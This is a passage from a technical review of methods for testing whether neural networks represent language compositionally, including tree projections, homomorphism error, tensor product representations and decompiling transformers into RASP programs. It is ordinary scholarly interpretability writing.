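Both measures need someone to supply the tree, so a network that combines words according to a different tree would get a poor score. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, avoid this by deriving the tree from the transformer itself. They start from the fact that in any bottom-up tree computation, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in the phrase. For example, "the old dog" would have the same vector in "the old dog barked" and "the old dog slept".

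For each span $p$ of consecutive words in a sentence $S$, they add up the last-layer vectors of its words to get $v_p^S$. They then block the attention from the span to the rest of the sentence and compute the sum again, which gives $\tilde v_p$. The distance between the two shows how much the context matters:

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,p) = d(v_p^S, \tilde v_p)$$

SCI stands for span contextual invariance, although a high value means the span is *not* invariant. A tree's total is the sum over its spans. To find a tree with a low total, $\hat T$, a search splits the sentence at the point where the two pieces depend least on their context, and then splits each piece the same way. The tree score compares this tree with the average over all possible trees $T$:

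$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \in D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) - \mathrm{SCI}(S,\hat T(S))\Big)$$

The subtraction is needed because a network that never mixed information between words would have a distance of zero for every span, and so would fit every tree perfectly. With the subtraction, it correctly scores 0.

This measure does not require training a student, but Murty and colleagues prove that the best tree's total distance is an upper bound on the error of the best possible tree-shaped student. The proof uses a student large enough to store the context-free vector of every span, so it puts no limit on the composition function. An unlimited composition function would make tree reconstruction error uninformative, but here the student is still limited because a stored phrase vector cannot change with the sentence around it.

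The transformer version of the flat teacher from the previous section scales the words of "old dogs bark" to (3, 0), (0, 3) and (6, 6) before averaging them. Given "old dogs" alone, it weights the two words equally and scales them to (4, 0) and (0, 4). The sum for "old dogs" is then (3, 3) in the sentence and (4, 4) alone. These point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. For "dogs bark", the sums are (6, 9) and (4, 8), with a distance of about 0.008. The method therefore picks the correct tree even though the network never builds a phrase vector.

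I don't think this counts as an error, since the two word vectors together do carry the phrase in a form that context doesn't change. But it means that a tree score is evidence about representation, not mechanism. Murty and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a tree can approximate a transformer well even if the transformer's attention pattern looks nothing like a tree.

They trained small encoder-decoder transformers on three tasks: translating sentences into logical formulas (COGS), carrying out nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET) and turning questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). The tree score rose during training in seven of eight encoders. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the derived trees also became more like the correct parses. A supervised probe's accuracy on COGS hardly changed after 4,000 training steps, so it would not have revealed most of these changes.

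The final trees are less impressive. On a scale where 100 means a tree has the same phrases as the correct parse, they scored 75.6 on COGS, 46.5 on M-PCFGSET and 48.0 on GeoQuery, while random trees scored 44.9, 26.8 and 41.0. A rule that ignores the transformer and always splits off the first word scored 75.2, 58.1 and 69.7, which is nearly the same on COGS and clearly better on the other two. Murty and colleagues also used the correct parses to choose the layer at which attention blocking starts, so the method was not fully unsupervised in practice.

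An intervention on the input gives better evidence for the derived trees. Murty and colleagues added noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of eight models, noise on a word in the same phrase had a larger effect than noise on an equally distant word outside it. The difference largely disappeared when the phrases came from random trees. The derived trees therefore describe how words influence one another in most of these models.

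It is doubtful that this carries over to Pandey's teachers. When Murty and colleagues trained encoders to fill in masked words, much as BERT was trained, no model's trees moved closer to the correct parses, and on COGS only the shallowest model became more tree-like. The datasets were small (GeoQuery has 434 training examples), and BERT was trained on vastly more text.

*StructLens* (2026) also builds trees without a parser, by linking tokens whose vectors are close together in a given layer. Any set of vectors yields such a tree, so only its shape is informative, for instance whether neighbouring words end up in the same branch. The method describes the geometry of a layer and does not test whether a phrase's vector is determined by its parts.

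### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to go further and change how compositional a network is. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then mapping them gives the same result as mapping them first and then combining. Their homomorphism error measures how far a layer's vectors $\Phi$ depart from this:

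$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\; \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $\circ$ combines two expressions, and $\star$ is a learned operator that combines their vectors. An and Du average the error over linear, bilinear and neural-network operators so that the result depends less on which operator is used.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands modelled on SCAN, a standard test of compositional generalisation. "Jump twice" should produce two jumps, and "look then walk" a look followed by a walk. The test commands were longer than the training ones. When they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands, test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted through the averages for each noise level gave $R^2 = 0.73$. However, the noise changed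 both quantities, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

An and Du therefore trained the network to reduce the modifier error by adding it to the training loss. The error fell, and test accuracy improved significantly ($p = 0.023$). They call this causal evidence that compositional structure improves generalisation.

There is a problem with the definition, though. They do not take the vector for "jump twice" from a separate state of the network but compute it as an average of the vectors for its parts:

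$$h_{\text{jump twice}} = \tfrac12\,(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}})$$

In the regularised training, the operator receives the vectors for both "jump" and "twice". It could reach zero error by returning their average, whether or not the transformer is compositional. The same is true for commands joined by "then". In the formula for measuring modifiers, the operator receives only the vector for "jump", so its error depends on how well that vector predicts the one for "twice". Stray words would make this prediction harder, however the network handles meaning.

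The extra loss term clearly affected the networks, but it may have worked as a general regulariser, for instance by shrinking the vectors, since smaller vectors have smaller squared errors. An and Du compared it only with ordinary training. A comparison with the same penalty on randomly paired words would have shown whether composition contributed to the gain.

### What each measure requires and can establish

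| Measure | Source of the tree | Function that merges the parts | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynNaMoN | treebank | learned, one per grammar rule | the sentence vector |
| Tree reconstruction error | the researcher | chosen in advance, sometimes with learned parameters | the vector or code of each whole input |
| Local composition prediction | treebank | learned, one for all phrases | the vector of each phrase on its own |
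| Tree Projections | the transformer's own vectors | unrestricted | the vectors of all phrases within the sentence |
| Homomorphism error | grammar of the artificial commands | learned, one per modifier or connector | an average of the parts' vectors |

These measures mostly address representation, rather than the other three claims set out at the start (description, reliance and mechanism). Tree Projections supports this claim best, because it looks at phrases inside a sentence and makes no assumption about the merge. Local composition prediction would support it if it beat copying by more. Tree reconstruction error can support it when the composition function is simple and a random-structure control does much worse.

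None of these measures tests reliance, because no one edited a phrase inside a trained network and checked whether the output changed to match. The noise experiment comes closest, but it examines only the encoder's vectors. Regularised training also intervenes, but it produces a different network. Even with a sound definition, it could show only that compositional vectors help a network learn, not whether a given trained network uses them.

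### Does tree-likeness predict generalisation?

If more tree-like networks reliably generalised better, that would be indirect evidence that the structure affects the networks' behaviour. The earliest results are mixed. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects in an invented code and a listener reconstructs them. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Codes with a low tree reconstruction error had a smaller drop in score on new objects ($r = 0.50$), but they also scored lower overall ($r = 0.57$), largely because many of them were trivial, such as sending the same message every time. A low error was clearly not necessary for generalising, since two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 did about equally well on new objects (0.61 and 0.59).

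Later studies of invented codes disagree about whether compositional codes generalise better. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports no correlation between a code's compositionality and how well it generalises, although new learners picked up compositional codes more easily. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) describes tasks on which non-compositional codes do as well or better. Auersperger and Pecina (2022) reply in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that compositionality does seem essential for generalisation when the test data are suitable. These studies concern short messages between networks, so they are at best a loose guide to the vectors inside a transformer.

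The transformer results are more favourable. Murty and colleagues saved copies of four-layer models throughout training and tested them on new combinations. On COGS and GeoQuery, both the tree score and the accuracy of the derived trees predicted performance on these combinations better than accuracy on familiar kinds of input. On M-PCFGSET, accuracy on familiar kinds of input was already a perfect predictor. The copies come from the same few training runs, and most measures improve during training, so these results show that the tree score is a useful indicator but not that it measures a cause.

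Murty, Sharma and colleagues compared models of different depths in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). One task was to turn statements into questions. "The dog will sleep" becomes "Will the dog sleep?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can bark will sleep", and the training data left out such sentences. With very long training, models often switched to the correct, hierarchical rule well after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Models of medium depth did so most often, and they also had the highest scores for how well a tree explains the model. Attention sparsity and the size of the weights did not distinguish these models from the others.

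The derived trees were close to correct syntax in all of these models, including the ones that failed to generalise, but the successful models followed their trees more closely. This appears to conflict with the 2022 finding that the accuracy of the trees was a good predictor, though that finding compared stages of training and this one compares depths. An and Du, by contrast, found that depth made almost no difference to either homomorphism error or generalisation, perhaps because their commands have much less nesting than English questions.

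Building the tree into a network gives more direct evidence that the tree can matter. As Murty and colleagues recount, McCoy, Frank and Linzen found in 2020 that tree-shaped networks generalised hierarchically only when they followed the correct parse. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in language models trained on text with the parse marked by brackets. Models with real parses did significantly better on tests of syntactic generalisation than models whose brackets always branched left or always branched right. Correct syntax can therefore help a network generalise, but it is not always sufficient. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses a simplified mathematical model of network training and finds that even when the inputs have compositional structure, the model can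 memorise examples or learn shortcuts, depending on the training data.

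## Replacing a transformer's vectors with a symbolic formula

The measures described so far score a student by the distance between its vectors and the teacher's. Distance counts errors of the same size equally, even though a large error in one direction may have little effect on later layers and a small error in another may badly disrupt them. A student that explains half the variance could therefore have captured everything the teacher uses, or very little of it. One way to find out is a substitution test, which feeds the student's vectors to the rest of the teacher and checks whether the output is still correct.

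The two kinds of score can differ widely. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained a recurrent network to reverse lists of six numbers. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single vector at each step. Their student explained only 83% of the variance in the network's final vector. Yet when the network's output stage ran on the student's vectors, it reversed every test list correctly, so the unexplained 17% made no difference to the task.

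McCoy and colleagues base their case for symbolic structure in neural networks on this test. They train the student, a single formula, only to match the teacher's vectors, not to produce correct answers, and they don't retrain the teacher to work with the formula's output. They argue that if the teacher still works when it runs on the formula's vectors, the formula must describe the part of the original vectors that the teacher uses. This argument is stronger than one based only on the distance between the two sets of vectors, because it takes into account how errors affect the teacher's output.

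### Fillers, roles and the formula

The formula is a tensor product representation (TPR), which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed as a way for a neural network to store a symbolic structure. It divides the structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. Their outer product, $f \otimes r$, is a table that contains each number in $f$ multiplied by each number in $r$. The formula adds up these tables, multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$:

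$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

For a small example, leave out the verb and let cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 0), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The tables for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

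The two sentences give different results here, whereas plain addition of word vectors would give the same result for both. Suppose $W$ adds the first number in the table to the fourth and the second to the third (reading row by row), and $b$ is (0, −1). The final vectors are then (4, 4) and (6, 2). A simple rule produced these numbers, but nothing about them looks like a subject or an object.

An operation called unbinding recovers a filler from the table. Multiplying the first table by (0, 1) gives (3, 0), the vector for "dogs", and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". This works because (0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with the object's role vector and 0 with the subject's, while (1, −1) has a dot product of 0 with the object's and 1 with the subject's. Exact unbinding is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent.

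The matrix $W$ lets the formula fit vectors of any size, including ones whose coordinates are in a different order, stretched or rotated. McCoy and colleagues compare it to the constant that converts metres to feet. The formula remains restrictive because a filler in a given role always contributes the same amount, whatever the other fillers are. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists of letters must satisfy

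$$h(\text{QMZ}) - h(\text{QS}) + h(\text{VS}) = h(\text{VMZ})$$

Most functions from lists to vectors don't satisfy this equation.

### Linear module networks as tensor products

Pandey's student with Linear modules has the same restriction, and a short derivation shows that it is a TPR whose roles are positions in the tree.

Leave the constants aside at first. As the section on SynNaMoN showed, the student then reduces to a sum with one matrix per word. Each of these matrices is a product with one factor for every module on the path from the root of the tree to the word, and each factor depends only on the module's rule and the branch that the path takes. With $M_p$ for the product along path $p$, and $p(i)$ for the path to word $i$, the student computes

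$$s = \sum_i M_{p(i)}\, w_i$$

Now give each path a role vector $e_p$ that has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The table $\sum_i w_i \otimes e_{p(i)}$ has one column per path, and each word's vector sits in the column for its path. If $W$ consists of the matrices $M_p$ side by side, then

$$W\Big(\sum_i w_i \otimes e_{p(i)}\Big) = \sum_i M_{p(i)}\, w_i = s$$

The constants differ from tree to tree, so a single $b$ cannot replace them. But each module's constant passes up the tree just as a word vector does, so treating it as an extra filler whose role is the path to that module makes the match exact.

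In the averaging example from the section on SynNaMoN, the role vectors are single numbers (¼ for each word in "old dogs" and ½ for "bark"), and the TPR is the flat teacher's sum.

Most TPRs with path roles, however, are not module networks. A TPR can assign unrelated matrices to two paths that share a step, but a module network must use the same factor for that step in both, which makes it the more specific hypothesis. A module network can also handle an unfamiliar path made of familiar steps, while a TPR with a separate vector for each path has no role vector for it.

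### Fitting and testing the formula

DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations", is a procedure for fitting a TPR to a trained network. The researcher first picks a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to each input element. An optimiser then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimise the mean squared error between the formula's vectors and the teacher's. Finally, the formula replaces the teacher's encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and the teacher's decoder produces an output from the formula's vector.

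The choice of role scheme is the hypothesis under test. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method and compared six schemes. For the digits 3, 1, 1, 6 they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right-to-left | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
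| Neighbours | edge, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 6 | 1, edge |
| Tree position | L | RLL | RLR | RR |
| Bag of words | same | same | same | same |

RLL means going right from the root of a tree, then left, then left again. The bag-of-words scheme gives every element the same role, so it records which digits are present but not where they are.

The score is the share of test inputs for which the decoder produces the entire correct output. Unlike fidelity as defined earlier, it compares the output with the correct answer rather than the teacher's. The two measures are nearly the same when the teacher is almost always right, as in the experiments with short lists, but can differ more when the teacher often makes mistakes.

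### Recurrent networks and the influence of the decoder

In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to encode a sequence of up to six digits as one vector of 60 numbers and then reproduce the sequence. Some encoders and decoders worked from left to right. Others were tree-shaped and grouped the digits by a fixed rule based on their values. A third kind combined a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one. The table gives the substitution scores for five combinations of encoder and decoder, averaged over five training runs.

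| Encoder | Decoder | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-to-right | left-to-right | 0.871 | 0.112 | 0.992 | 0.246 | 0.001 |
| tree | tree | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.958 | 0.009 |
| left-to-right | tree | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.881 | 0.009 |
| tree | left-to-right | 0.708 | 0.330 | 0.865 | 0.529 | 0.007 |
| two-way | two-way | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.006 |

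The last row shows that the method can fail. The two-way network reproduced 83% of the sequences, but no role scheme came close to describing its vectors. It may have used an untested scheme or a code that is not a TPR, or it may not have learned a reliable code.

The two mixed combinations are the most relevant to structured distillation. An encoder that read the digits from left to right produced vectors with tree-position roles when its decoder was tree-shaped. An encoder that combined the digits along a tree, but had a left-to-right decoder, produced vectors that bidirectional roles described much better than tree positions did. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the decoder largely determines the roles. In both cases the best-fitting roles did not match the encoder's known procedure, so a good fit with tree roles is a poor guide to how an encoder computed its vector.

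The task similarly influenced which roles fit the vectors. Right-to-left roles described the vectors well in networks that reversed the sequence (0.986). In networks that sorted the digits, a bag of words did almost as well (0.892) as any other scheme, as expected when the original order no longer matters.

The matrix $W$ was essential. For a network that reversed digits, the best formula with $W$ scored 0.99, while no formula without it scored above 0.001. The results therefore support the claim that the vectors are TPRs up to a linear transformation, but not that the filler-role products are visible in the vectors' raw values.

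### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder's final output is the embedding, so it has no decoder to run on the formula's vectors, and the same difficulty would arise with Pandey's teachers. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the original embeddings, froze them, and counted how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the formula's vector as for the real one. This score measures agreement, so it is closer to fidelity than the digit scores are.

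They tested four encoders from before the transformer era. InferSent and Skip-thought read words in sequence, while SPINN and a network trained to rate film reviews combined them along a parse tree. On three tasks (rating sentiment, detecting paraphrases and judging similarity), a bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. Structure made more difference on a fourth task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

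| Teacher | Left-to-right | Bidirectional | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Skip-thought | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Film-review network | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SPINN | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Tree positions worked best for the two tree-shaped encoders. The choice between structured schemes made no difference for InferSent, and none of them worked for Skip-thought. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are mostly a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information. They acknowledge that the encoders might instead use a robust structure that none of their schemes could express.

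Sentence analogies gave independent evidence that the encoders' vectors have some structure. If the roles are positions counted from the left, then "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. The equation should fail if positions are counted from the right. Across a set of such analogies, each designed to hold only under certain role schemes, the bag of words was the worst match for all four encoders.

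These results suggest a further control for SynNaMoN. A tree-shaped student also receives the words, so it could reproduce much of an embedding from which words occur. Comparing it with a bag-of-words student would measure how much the tree adds.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) then applied the method to BERT, according to McCoy and colleagues. Pandey later distilled the same transformer.

### Letter tasks in four architectures

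The 2026 paper begins with a broader version of the digit experiments. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters, where interleaving means taking letters alternately from the start and the end. They used four architectures: recurrent networks, simple feed-forward networks, ordinary transformers, and a modified transformer in which the decoder has access only to the vector at the first input position.

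The modified version, called a bottleneck transformer, has to represent the whole list in one vector. An ordinary transformer would be a weak test of how a network combines several items, because it produces one vector per letter, and each vector has to represent only one letter and its position.

Ten training runs for each architecture and task, with five role schemes per run, gave 600 students. Students with bidirectional roles averaged above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve settings and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. A bag of words failed on all three tasks but did well on networks that sorted letters alphabetically. Bidirectional roles also beat neighbour roles, even though neighbour roles give the student more parameters.

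A student with bidirectional roles can score highly even if the teacher counts only from the left, because the student can give all roles with the same left-hand position the same vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that some TPR fits, and they don't try to find the simplest one. This is enough for the hypothesis that networks use some kind of TPR, but anyone testing a particular structure, as Pandey did, would have to show that simpler roles fail.

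### Period vectors in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models with publicly available parameters: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each model, they examined the vector of the period at five depths, after three kinds of text: lists of three to five nouns, sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and more complex sentences with passives, conjunctions and subordinate clauses.

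A language model has no component that turns the period's vector back into a sentence. To test whether the vector contains the sentence, the researchers trained a new six-layer transformer to write out the text from that vector alone. This decoder reproduced all of the simple sentences, and usually over 85% of the lists and over half of the complex sentences. A single wrong word counted as a failure. For the substitution test, the researchers gave the formula's vectors to the same decoder.

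The scores therefore measure a decoder that the researchers built. Like a probe's accuracy, they do not show that the language model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming, which was one reason for their next experiment.

On the simple sentences, a formula with roles for subject, verb and object was perfect. On the lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. The complex sentences are the most interesting for Pandey's hypothesis because a word's position in the sentence can differ from its syntactic position. On these, bidirectional roles did substantially better than syntactic roles, which McCoy and colleagues defined by the path from a word to the root of a dependency parse (a tree that links each word to the word it depends on). They conclude that the period's vector mainly records word order, not syntax, and report that follow-up analyses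 supported this.

The task may have partly favoured this result, since a decoder that writes out words in order mostly needs information about their order. A decoder trained to answer questions about who did what might use other information in the same vector. Even so, a syntactic student did worse than a non-syntactic one on sentences that could distinguish the two.

### A copy that works better than the original

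With complex sentences, the new decoder often did much better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, even though it wasn't trained on the formula's vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones.

McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the real vectors are approximately symbolic. On their account, the period's vector contains a noisy TPR that the decoder learned to rely on, and the noise causes many of the decoder's errors. The formula supplies the same structure without the noise, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes. They connect this with limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 position that neural networks approach symbol systems without ever matching them exactly.

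Alternatively, the student may correct the teacher's errors instead of copying them. The student computes its vector from the correct words and positions, which the researcher supplies. If the language model's vector no longer encodes an adjective, the student still receives that adjective as input and adds its usual contribution. Training with mean squared error encourages this because it leads the student to learn the average contribution of each word in each role and to leave out whatever varies between sentences.

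The gain in accuracy counts against the formula's fidelity to the transformer. If the decoder is right on 71% of sentences with the transformer's vectors and on 96% with the formula's, its outputs must differ on at least 25% of sentences, so the formula can match the transformer on at most 75%. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues similarly found that classifiers trained on the formula's vectors sometimes outperformed classifiers trained on the original embeddings.

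The two accounts are partly compatible. The decoder learned only from real vectors, so it could hardly do so well on the formula's vectors unless the real ones contained something close to the same structure. This part of the argument is convincing, but it is less clear that everything the formula leaves out is noise. The remainder could represent how the words in a sentence modify one another's meaning, or the model's predictions about the text that follows, and a decoder that only has to list the words would not need either. One could check this by replacing the language model's vector at the period with the formula's. If the model's predictions for the following text got worse, the remainder would contain something the model uses.

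### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

The next experiment removes the new decoder. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (making it passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question). They then replaced the model's vectors with the formula's at every token in the variable part of the input, in all 25 layers. They kept the model's own vectors for the fixed instructions, and the model generated its answer from this mixture.

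The researchers fitted a separate formula for each layer and task, which took over 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end graphics cards. They compared five role schemes to find out whether each token's vector represents only that token or the earlier ones as well, and whether the roles are general positions in the text or positions specific to the task.

Under the most successful scheme, each vector represents the current token and all earlier ones, using task-specific roles. Each role combines the position of the represented token with the position of the token whose vector represents it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" contains five filler-role pairs, one of which binds "spy" to the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". Roles need both positions because an adjective such as "tall" should affect the noun it describes differently from a noun elsewhere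 in the sentence.

With this scheme, the model's accuracy on the formula's vectors was close to its normal accuracy on all six tasks. The largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. A scheme based only on word order did worse, but still reasonably well.

This is much better evidence about the language model than the period experiment, because the model itself has to use the vectors. A hand-written parser does give the student the answer to the hard part. In the programming task, for example, a role can be "second letter in the list that is the value of x", and the parser works out which letter that is. But the student could only learn role vectors that helped it predict the model's vectors. If GPT-OSS-20b represented a letter the same way whichever variable it belonged to, training would not have pushed the roles for x and y toward different vectors, and the model could not have used those vectors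 to find the right list.

Two other limits are more serious. First, the score again counts correct answers rather than agreement with the original model. The original model gets only 76% of syllogisms right, so the model with replaced vectors could match that accuracy while getting different problems right. Counting how often the two give the same answer, including wrong answers, would show whether this happens.

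Second, the model may compensate for what the formula leaves out. The formula adds up separate contributions from each number in an arithmetic problem and has no term for a combination of two numbers. Suppose that GPT-OSS-20b normally works out −6 × 3 while it reads the input and stores the result, −18, separately. The formula would omit the −18, but the model could still multiply the two numbers later, when it generates the answer. The test would then succeed even though the formula had left out a step of the model's computation. This is only a possibility, but similar compensation occurred when McGrath and colleagues knocked out attention layers.

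A successful test therefore shows that the formula's vectors are sufficient for the task, but not that the model's computation depends on each filler-role pair in the way the formula implies. To test for this dependence, McCoy and colleagues edited single pairs inside the model's own vectors, a method called constituent surgery. They also checked whether the formula could predict pairs withheld from its training.

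The formula is not a claim about mechanism, so it does not imply that a transformer ever computes an outer product of a filler and a role. A good fit also does not identify a unique code, because with suitable choices of $W$, $f$ and $r$ the formula can imitate all the other major proposals for binding fillers to roles in a vector, such as holographic reduced representations.

### Deriving other methods from the formula

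If a network's vectors are TPRs, that should explain why other methods of studying them work. Zhang and McCoy test this prediction for four methods. Most of their language experiments use sentences of the form "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fit a formula with three roles to each model's sentence vectors, then use it to construct each of the four methods without training a separate tool.

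*Analogies.* Researchers have long known that differences between vectors can be consistent, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" being close to "queen". The formula predicts this. If two sentences differ only in their subject, every other term cancels and the difference is

$$h_1 - h_2 = W\big((f_1 - f_2) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

which is the same for every verb and object. Differences calculated from the formula completed analogies at least as accurately as differences between real vectors.

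*Linear probes.* A linear probe for the subject amounts to unbinding. One subtracts $b$ from the vector, applies an approximate inverse of $W$ to recover the table, multiplies the table by the unbinding vector for the subject, and compares the result with the vector of each occupation. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one linear probe. On Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject 99.7% of the time, against 99.9% for a trained probe. The gap was larger elsewhere. On ModernBERT, an embedding model, this kind of probe identified the subject 89.6% of the time, against 99.3% for a trained one.

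The constructed probes also tended to fail where the trained ones did. In one recurrent network that reversed lists, the trained probe for the first item was right 58.7% of the time and the constructed one 57.3%. Yet when given the formula's vectors, the network's decoder reversed 99.96% of the lists correctly. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) and by Bronzini and colleagues (2025) that builds the formula into the probe itself to decode information of this kind from transformers.

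Sparse autoencoders break a vector down into a few active features, chosen from a large set. Zhang and McCoy constructed one with a feature for each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject". It explained 92% to 99% of the variance in six models, usually somewhat less than trained autoencoders did. This suggests that seemingly unrelated features in an autoencoder may share parts, since "actor as subject" and "actor as object" use the same filler vector.

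In activation patching, the experimenter copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and McCoy used prompts in which the model had to name the subject of an earlier sentence. They built the patch from one real vector and the formula's prediction of the difference between the two runs' subjects. The effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in three language models. This is an easier test than replacing a whole vector, because most of the patched vector is still the model's own. The correlation also includes many positions where neither kind of patch would be expected to have much effect.

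The four derivations show that the formula can account for a range of earlier findings, but they don't rule out other explanations. For instance, consistent differences between sentences would appear in any code where each slot adds a fixed amount, whether or not subject and object share their filler vectors. $W$ also usually has no exact inverse, because the table contains far more numbers than the model's vector. Zhang and McCoy found an approximate inverse that works, but say they have no principled explanation for why it does.

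Their fits also support Pandey's suggestion that sentence embeddings compose linearly. For three transformers built to produce embeddings, the formula explained 90% to 94% of the variance on new sentences, compared with 64% to 74% for the period vectors of three language models. The formula contains no phrase vectors and no interactions between words, so for these sentences nearly all of the embedding is a sum of separate contributions. This is much clearer evidence than the SynNaMoN scores provide. However, it cannot show that the composition follows syntax, because the sentences all have the same form, with the subject always the second word and the object always the last.

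## Rewriting a transformer as a program or a sparse replacement

DISCOVER describes a transformer's vectors but not the steps that produce them. Other researchers want to replace those steps with a surrogate that a person can read and a computer can run in the transformer's place. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) calls a complete rewrite of this kind the greatest ambition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

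The main argument for this approach is that a surrogate must be complete to run. A verbal explanation can leave out a step without anyone noticing, but a program with a missing step will usually give wrong answers.

### Decompiling a transformer into a program

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Researchers already knew how to compile a RASP program into a transformer, but had no general way to recover a program from a transformer trained in the ordinary way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this with small transformers built like GPT-2 in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translate the whole transformer into a dialect called D-RASP, then delete as much of the program as they can.

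The translation expresses attention in terms of tokens and positions. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = Et_i + Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. An attention head has two further matrices, $Q$ and $K$, which determine how strongly position $i$ draws on an earlier position $s$. This score expands into four terms:

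$$x_i^\top Q^\top K x_s = t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_s + t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top K P)\,p_s + p_i^\top(P^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_s + p_i^\top(P^\top Q^\top K P)\,p_s$$

The matrix in the first bracket has a row and a column for each vocabulary token, so a reader can look up how strongly a "b" draws on an earlier "a". In D-RASP, each of the four terms is a *select* operation. An *aggregate* operation uses the scores to take a weighted average over the current and earlier positions. An *element-wise* operation performs the function of an MLP, and a *project* operation turns the result into scores for the next token.

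The program has a separate variable for every route through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer translates into 56 lines and a four-layer transformer into 16,201,616 lines.

The translation is exact only if normalisation is a linear step. Transformers normalise each vector by dividing it by a measure of its own spread, which is not linear, so Huang and colleagues replace this measure with a constant. Decompilation fails if the replacement changes the transformer's outputs too much.

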